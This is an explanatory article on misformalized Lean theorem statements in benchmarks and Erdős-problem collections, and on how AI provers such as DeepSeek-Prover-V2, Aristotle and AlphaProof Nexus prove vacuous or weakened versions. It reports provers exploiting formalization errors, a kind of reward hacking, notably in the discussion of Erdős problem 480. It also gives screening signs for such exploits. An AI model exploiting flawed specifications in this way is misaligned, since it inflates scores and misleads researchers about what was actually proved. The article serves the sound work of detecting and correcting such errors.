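The known cases are few, but they make up a larger share of solved problems on harder benchmarks. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 217 miniF2F test problems, one of which had a vacuous statement, and 49 PutnamBench problems, two of which had weakened statements. If the exploit of `imosl_2011_c6` came from the CombiBench evaluation, it was 1 of the 12 problems solved there. These counts are minimums because they include only the cases that somebody noticed.

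The formula explains the pattern. Of all the problems a prover solves, the share that are vacuous or weakened is

$$\frac{vq}{(1 - v - f)\,p + vq}.$$

Suppose that 2% of the statements are vacuous or weakened, that the prover solves half of these, and that no statements are false. If the prover solves 80% of the faithful problems, about 1% of its successes are on faulty statements. If it solves only 1% of the faithful problems, about half of its successes are on faulty statements. So an error rate that hardly matters on school exercises can make success on very hard problems almost uninformative until someone reads the statements.

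### Signs of exploitation in accepted proofs

Reading every accepted proof takes too long for a large benchmark or a training run, but some signs can help a reviewer decide where to start. Searching for counterexamples doesn't help at this stage, because a statement with a valid proof has none.

Unused hypotheses are one sign that a proof exploits a wrong statement. Lean's proof term contains the hypotheses that the proof relies on, so a program can list the ones that never appear. The exploit of `imosl_2011_c6` that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print uses the faulty claim that no number below N is a period, but it doesn't use the hypothesis that N is a period or the definition of a "ubiquitous" word, which is what the problem is about. Legitimate proofs also leave hypotheses unused, since many problems include unnecessary conditions. An unused definition of the main object is more suspicious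 than an unused condition such as x > 0.

A proof gives stronger evidence when it derives `False` before it does anything with the conclusion, as in the same exploit. Rerunning a proof with `False` as the conclusion finds such cases automatically, but it misses contradictions inside the conclusion. The DeepSeek example from 2024 had one of these, and "proved" a = 3 from a condition that could never hold. Changing the answer to a = 4 exposes the problem, because the same argument proves that too. This test works best on equations. A sound proof of x ≤ 5 may also prove x ≤ 6, so for an inequality the reviewer has to change the bound to one that should fail.

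An unusually short proof suggests a wrong statement only if the problem is hard. Lean's automatic tactics can finish many school exercises in one line, and according to Ospanov and colleagues, the longest proof that Goedel-Prover wrote for miniF2F had only about ten lines. A two-line proof of an olympiad problem, however, deserves a closer look. For Erdős problem 124, a trivial proof by Aristotle revealed the statement's weak wording.

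None of these signs is conclusive, but together they could save reviewers a lot of reading. If 30 of 1,000 accepted proofs are exploits, and the signs flag 24 of them along with 10% of the honest proofs, a reviewer would find 24 exploits by reading 121 proofs. A random sample of 121 would contain about four. The screen would still miss six exploits, so passing it does not show that a benchmark score is free of them.

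Weakened statements are the hardest to catch this way, because their proofs may show none of these signs. Language models can help by suggesting which statements to compare with their original problems. On 92 problems selected for this purpose, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the errors that Ammanamanchi and colleagues had labelled, but only 30% of its warnings were correct. The problems that the prover solved are worth checking first, because only they can inflate a score.

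## From late 2025: provers meet misformalized open problems

When a prover exploits a wrongly formalized school exercise, a reader can compare its proof with the known solution and see that something is missing. An open problem has no known solution, so if a prover settles one in a page, either everybody has overlooked an easy argument, which does happen, or the Lean statement is not the problem that people were stuck on. Mistakes in open problems can also do more harm, because a wrong version of a famous conjecture can lead a company to announce a discovery that nobody has made, while one wrong statement in a benchmark barely changes a score.

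### Erdős problem 124

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. *Formal Conjectures* has Lean versions of many of them. In late November 2025, Boris Alexeev ran Harmonic's prover Aristotle on the Lean version of problem 124, which had been open for almost 30 years, and Aristotle produced a proof within hours.

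The problem starts with some whole numbers $d_1 < \dots < d_r$, called bases, each at least 3, with

$$\frac{1}{d_1 - 1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r - 1} \ge 1.$$

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of the bases that uses each power of each base at most once.

The problem's difficulty depends on whether 1, the zeroth power of every base, is allowed. Burr, Erdős and colleagues posed the version in which the exponents start above zero in *Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (1996). Erdős left out this condition when he repeated the question in two problem collections in 1997.

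With 1 allowed, the problem is easy. List all the powers in increasing order. A known result, Brown's criterion, says that sums of distinct terms reach every positive integer if the list starts with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. Take any power $x$ in the list, and let $d_i^m$ be the first power of $d_i$ that is not below $x$. The smaller powers of $d_i$ add up to

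$$1 + d_i + \dots + d_i^{m-1} = \frac{d_i^m - 1}{d_i - 1} \ge \frac{x - 1}{d_i - 1}.$$

Summing over all the bases gives at least $x - 1$, which is exactly what the criterion requires.

Without the 1s, each base's sum falls by 1, and the guarantee drops to $x - 1 - r$. The bases 3, 4 and 7 can then no longer make 1, 2, 5, 6 or 8. The argument above doesn't show whether such gaps eventually stop, which is the harder question.

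The Lean statement followed the easy version. It also contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but according to *Formal Conjectures*, Aristotle's proof does not use it. The proof therefore covers the whole question as Erdős worded it in 1997.

Mathematicians noticed the discrepancy quickly. On 30 November, Nguyễn (2025) posted the news on the Lean forum in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*. Within an hour, Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". About two and a half hours later, Bloom explained there that Erdős had asked two versions and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. By then, a participant on the problem website had written out the proof for human readers, and it was very short.

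On one reading, Aristotle solved the problem. Bloom called the result a correct proof of something Erdős had asked in at least one source. On the other, the real problem is the 1996 version, which remained open, and Erdős miswrote it in 1997. Bloom thought this possible but pointed out that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument either, which is weak evidence that its authors had missed it. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, which documents the revised Lean file, now has separate theorems for the two versions and credits Alexeev and Aristotle with proving the 1997 version.

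Harmonic trained Aristotle's proof search with reinforcement learning and used Lean to check the proofs, so the training rewarded Aristotle, like DeepSeek-Prover-V2, for exploiting any flaw that made a statement easier to prove. But problem 124 is poor evidence that Aristotle had learned to do this, because a short proof like the one above is the natural way to prove the theorem it was given, and a prover trained only on faithful statements would look for the same kind of proof. Aristotle's proof also didn't use the one outright mistake in the Lean version.

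Problem 480 looks more like an exploit. The mathematician Baez counts it among Aristotle's early Erdős results, but says that Aristotle "found a trivial proof by exploiting a formalization error". The error was in the Lean formalization, not in Erdős's wording. Nobody has compared Aristotle with a version from before its reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether training made such proofs more likely.

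According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Google's Gemini Deep Think proved a key identity for problem 367 in about ten minutes, and Aristotle completed the Lean version. The formalization took two to three hours, and Alexeev wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits". This precaution is sensible because the statement is usually a few lines long, and igorrivin found that about a third of Aristotle's own formalizations of textbook problems were wrong.

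### When the question itself is vague

In problem 728, the Lean was faithful to a defective text. The problem concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, and asks how far a + b can exceed n. As the website had it, a and b had to be larger than εn for a given ε, and the question was whether a + b could exceed n + C log n for any constant C. But if b = n, the condition becomes

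$$a!\,n! \mid n!\,a!,$$

which always holds. For any ε below 1, one can then make a as large as one likes.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how this was resolved. On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced a proof that Aristotle had written from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the problem, and people on the website's forum agreed to call it a partial result. They also agreed on what the problem should say. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to that version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a second formal proof.

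The final theorem says that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ and 0 < ε < 1/2 there are infinitely many solutions with

$$\varepsilon n \le a, b \le (1 - \varepsilon)n, \qquad C_1 \log n < a + b - n < C_2 \log n.$$

The upper limit on a and b excludes b = n. Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regarded as fully solved by AI without human help. The first attempt also had a valid proof, but mathematicians decided after a discussion that it did not count as a full solution.

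Google DeepMind ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran AlphaProof Nexus, which in its full form combines Gemini with AlphaProof, on all 353 Erdős statements then in *Formal Conjectures*. The system proved or disproved nine of them, and after each success experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

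In two of the nine, the difficulty was the word "density". The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of the numbers up to N that are in the set. If this fraction keeps oscillating and has no limit, the set still has a lower and an upper density, which are the lowest and highest values the fraction keeps coming close to. The system first found proofs with "density" read as natural density. The text of problem 125 was then changed to say "lower density" and that of problem 741(i) to say "upper density", and the system solved both amended versions.

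The answer to 741(i) depends on the definition of density. The problem takes a set A whose sums of two elements have positive density and asks whether A can be split into two parts that each have the same property. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the system disproved the claim for natural density and proved it for upper density, and that the version for lower density is still open.

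Adamczewski and Bloom also point out that the nine successes belong to seven numbered problems, because two problems contributed two parts each. The system unambiguously resolved four of the seven. It settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138, so both problems remain open. The website lists problem 741 as solved despite the ambiguity. None of this casts doubt on the nine proofs, but "nine Erdős problems" gives a rather different impression of the results than "four Erdős problems" does.

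A prover can also solve a weaker version of a problem without anyone finding the proof suspicious. Problem 57 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of open problems asks whether two spaces of functions are the same. AlphaProof Nexus solved it for real-valued functions. Green told Tsoukalas and colleagues that the problem was meant for complex-valued functions, and the system could not immediately settle that version. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample on a group with three elements, and the system proved that it works. The error came to light because Green was available to explain his question, which is no longer possible for problems posed by Erdős.

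Problems that ask for a value have a further weakness. In Lean, the solver fills in a blank with the answer and proves that it is right. If the question is "what is the smallest n with property P?", a solver could enter the Lean expression for "the smallest n with property P", and the proof would be routine. Lean has no test for whether an answer is informative, so people have to judge that. An answer can also change the meaning of the question if the number type isn't fixed. *Formal Conjectures* explains that for "1 / 2 * 2 = ?", a solver can enter either the rational number 1 or, because of whole-number division, the natural number 0. Its current format therefore fixes the type of the answer in advance.

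### What provers found in *Formal Conjectures*

By November 2026 the collection had 7,559 statements, including 1,642 open research problems, and contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations. Provers found only some of these, and *Formal Conjectures* does not report how many. It does report that people who inspect the results of regular AlphaProof runs mostly find wrong statements. The table gives an example of each kind of error.

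| Source of the error | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean syntax | 9 | A misplaced bracket puts "= ∞" inside a limit |
| Lean's types and definitions | 103 | "All coefficients are odd" includes the zeros beyond a polynomial's degree |
| Wrong content in the translation | 140 | A hypothesis in the text is missing from the Lean |
| Convention that the text leaves unstated | 23 | The text means "for large N", and the Lean covers every N |
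| Text altered in retelling | 15 | "At most ℵ₀" has become "ℵ₀" |
| Mistake in the question | 1 | Problem 728 |

The first three rows, 87% of the total, are mistakes that a reader could catch by carefully comparing the Lean code with the text. The other 39 mistakes are already in the text, so a reader might miss them this way.

The "ℵ₀" example comes from problem 918, about infinite graphs. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours its points need so that joined points differ in colour, and ℵ₀, ℵ₁ and ℵ₂ are the first three infinite sizes. The problem asks for a graph with ℵ₂ points and chromatic number ℵ₂ in which every part with ℵ₁ points has chromatic number at most ℵ₀. A draft of the Lean version required *exactly* ℵ₀, as one of the two original sources does.

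No graph can satisfy that condition. If a part of size ℵ₁ is coloured with ℵ₀ colours, at least one colour must cover ℵ₁ points. No two of those points are joined, so they form a part of size ℵ₁ that needs only one colour. AlphaProof found a trivial solution of this version, and commenters on the website found one for a related reading. These solutions led people to clarify the text.

An error in a definition affects every statement that uses it. Under one definition, a group had polynomial growth if the number of elements within n steps of the identity was at most C·nᵈ for every natural number n, including 0. At n = 0 there is one such element, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0, so only finite groups met the definition. A theorem about infinite groups of polynomial growth would have been vacuous.

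### Provers as detectors of wrong statements

An exploit that spoils a benchmark score can be useful to the people who maintain the statements. In Nguyễn's thread, Joseph Myers suggested running provers on everything in *Formal Conjectures* and reporting the misformalizations they expose along with the successes and failures. Fatigue doesn't limit a prover as it would a human reviewer of Lean statements, and when a prover exploits a mistake, its proof usually makes the mistake easy to find. A learned habit of testing hypotheses for contradictions helps with this work.

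*EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that runs an open DeepSeek model not specially trained for theorem proving. On two program verification benchmarks, the service refuted ten statements, one of which lacked a necessary precondition. The ten refutations cost $0.26 in total.

A prover's failure to find a refutation is much weaker evidence. Ganguly and colleagues also tried to refute the 96 problems they had failed to prove in StochBench, a benchmark of graduate probability theory, spending an hour on each. They refuted two. They say the lack of refutations for the other 94 is consistent with correct and difficult statements, but it is also consistent with false statements that take more than an hour to refute. Nearly all of the 96 assume properties of objects that Mathlib does not define. If such assumptions contradicted each other, the statement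 would be vacuously true and no refutation would exist.

*Formal Conjectures* directly tests how many misformalizations provers miss. Its maintainers audited a fixed sample of 100 statements, drawn from everything except the open problems, and found at least 14 unfaithful. Four of these were unprovable as written. AlphaProof exposed none of the four, since ten independent runs on the same sample at each of two search budgets produced no disproofs. Another seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the originals, and a proof of one of those would look entirely normal. The other three were weaker than intended, and at most two of them had a trivial shortcut.

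The most worrying errors in formalized open problems are statements that are slightly too weak but still hard to prove. Suppose a collection has 1,000 open problems, and 40 of the Lean versions are too weak, including 25 that are weak enough to be easy. A prover solves 20 of the easy ones and 5 faithful problems. A reviewer who reads all 25 proofs finds 20 errors. But 20 weakened statements remain, and 15 of them still look like ordinary research problems. If a stronger prover later solves one of these, the proof will probably be long and ingenious, so nobody will suspect the statement of being too easy.

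This also biases which errors get fixed. DeepSeek's corrections to miniF2F mostly fixed impossible statements, but with open problems people inspect the successes, so they mostly find statements that were too easy or that turned out to be false. Errors that leave a problem undecided can remain for years.

Other checks can catch some of those errors. More than a third of *Formal Conjectures* consists of supporting statements that test definitions, and almost all of them have proofs. The collection also includes solved special cases next to open problems, because a disproof of a case known to be true points to a faulty definition. Tsoukalas and colleagues tested AlphaProof Nexus on 492 open questions from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, which Gemini had translated into Lean. Before attempting each conjecture, the system had to prove that the Lean definition gave the right first few terms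 of the sequence. Human reviewers then accepted 44 of its proofs as correctly formalized and new. The checks on first terms test only the definition of the sequence, so they would miss a mistake in the conjecture about it.

### Checking the statements behind the major results of 2026

For several of the best-known results of 2026, the Lean statement existed before the proof. OpenAI proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time under an outside force. *Formal Conjectures* reports that OpenAI's Lean theorem is the collection's own statement with only the imports, labels and notation changed. So people other than the solvers wrote the statement, and nobody could have adjusted it to fit the proof.

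That is valuable but not sufficient, since the statement of problem 124 also came from *Formal Conjectures* and existed in advance. The Navier–Stokes problem has a further safeguard, the official text written for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize. It sets out four precise alternatives, labelled A to D, and the proof establishes C and D, which both allow an outside force. Some people may find the problem more interesting without a force, but using one is not a loophole in the Lean version.

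The Jacobian conjecture says that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. Levent Alpöge found an explicit counterexample in three dimensions with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This result depends less on the formal statement, because anyone can check the counterexample without Lean by computing the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. A formal proof against the existing statement in *Formal Conjectures* then confirmed the result.

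The Lean definitions matter more in the Hopf problem, which asks whether the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, roughly a consistent way of using complex coordinates on it. An error in the definition of a complex structure could make the theorem much easier to prove. Alpöge announced a construction, and Alexeev published a formal proof that matches the statement already in the collection. Confidence in the result comes from that earlier statement, its reviewers and the library definitions it uses.

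In 1946 Erdős conjectured a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. One form of this unit-distance conjecture says that, for some constant C, there are at most n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a Lean formalization of a short disproof by Alpöge, proves that for every C there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more such pairs than this bound allows. Comparing the quantifiers shows that this is the exact negation of that form. The theorem alone does not rule out the looser bound n^(1 + o(1)), in which the extra exponent may shrink to zero more slowly than any C/log log n.

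Adamczewski and Bloom made comparing formal statements with the originals part of the design of their benchmark, which has 68 conjectures from Erdős's problems. They took 50 of the Lean statements from *Formal Conjectures* and produced the other 18 by machine translation, and Bloom checked each of those 18 against the original. Where the original could be read as several questions, Bloom chose the one closest to the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest. They also avoided statements with a blank for the answer. The chromatic number of the plane, for example, is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so they wrote a separate conjecture for each value, for a model to prove or disprove.

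In the main test, with a budget of $300 per conjecture, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 and four other models settled none. Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five. One of the five was a disproof of problem 1, a conjecture Erdős posed in 1931 about sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. Bloom worked through that proof and recast it in terms of lattices. Someone who reworks a proof this way is likely to notice if it proves something other than the intended theorem, but the work takes far longer than running Comparator.
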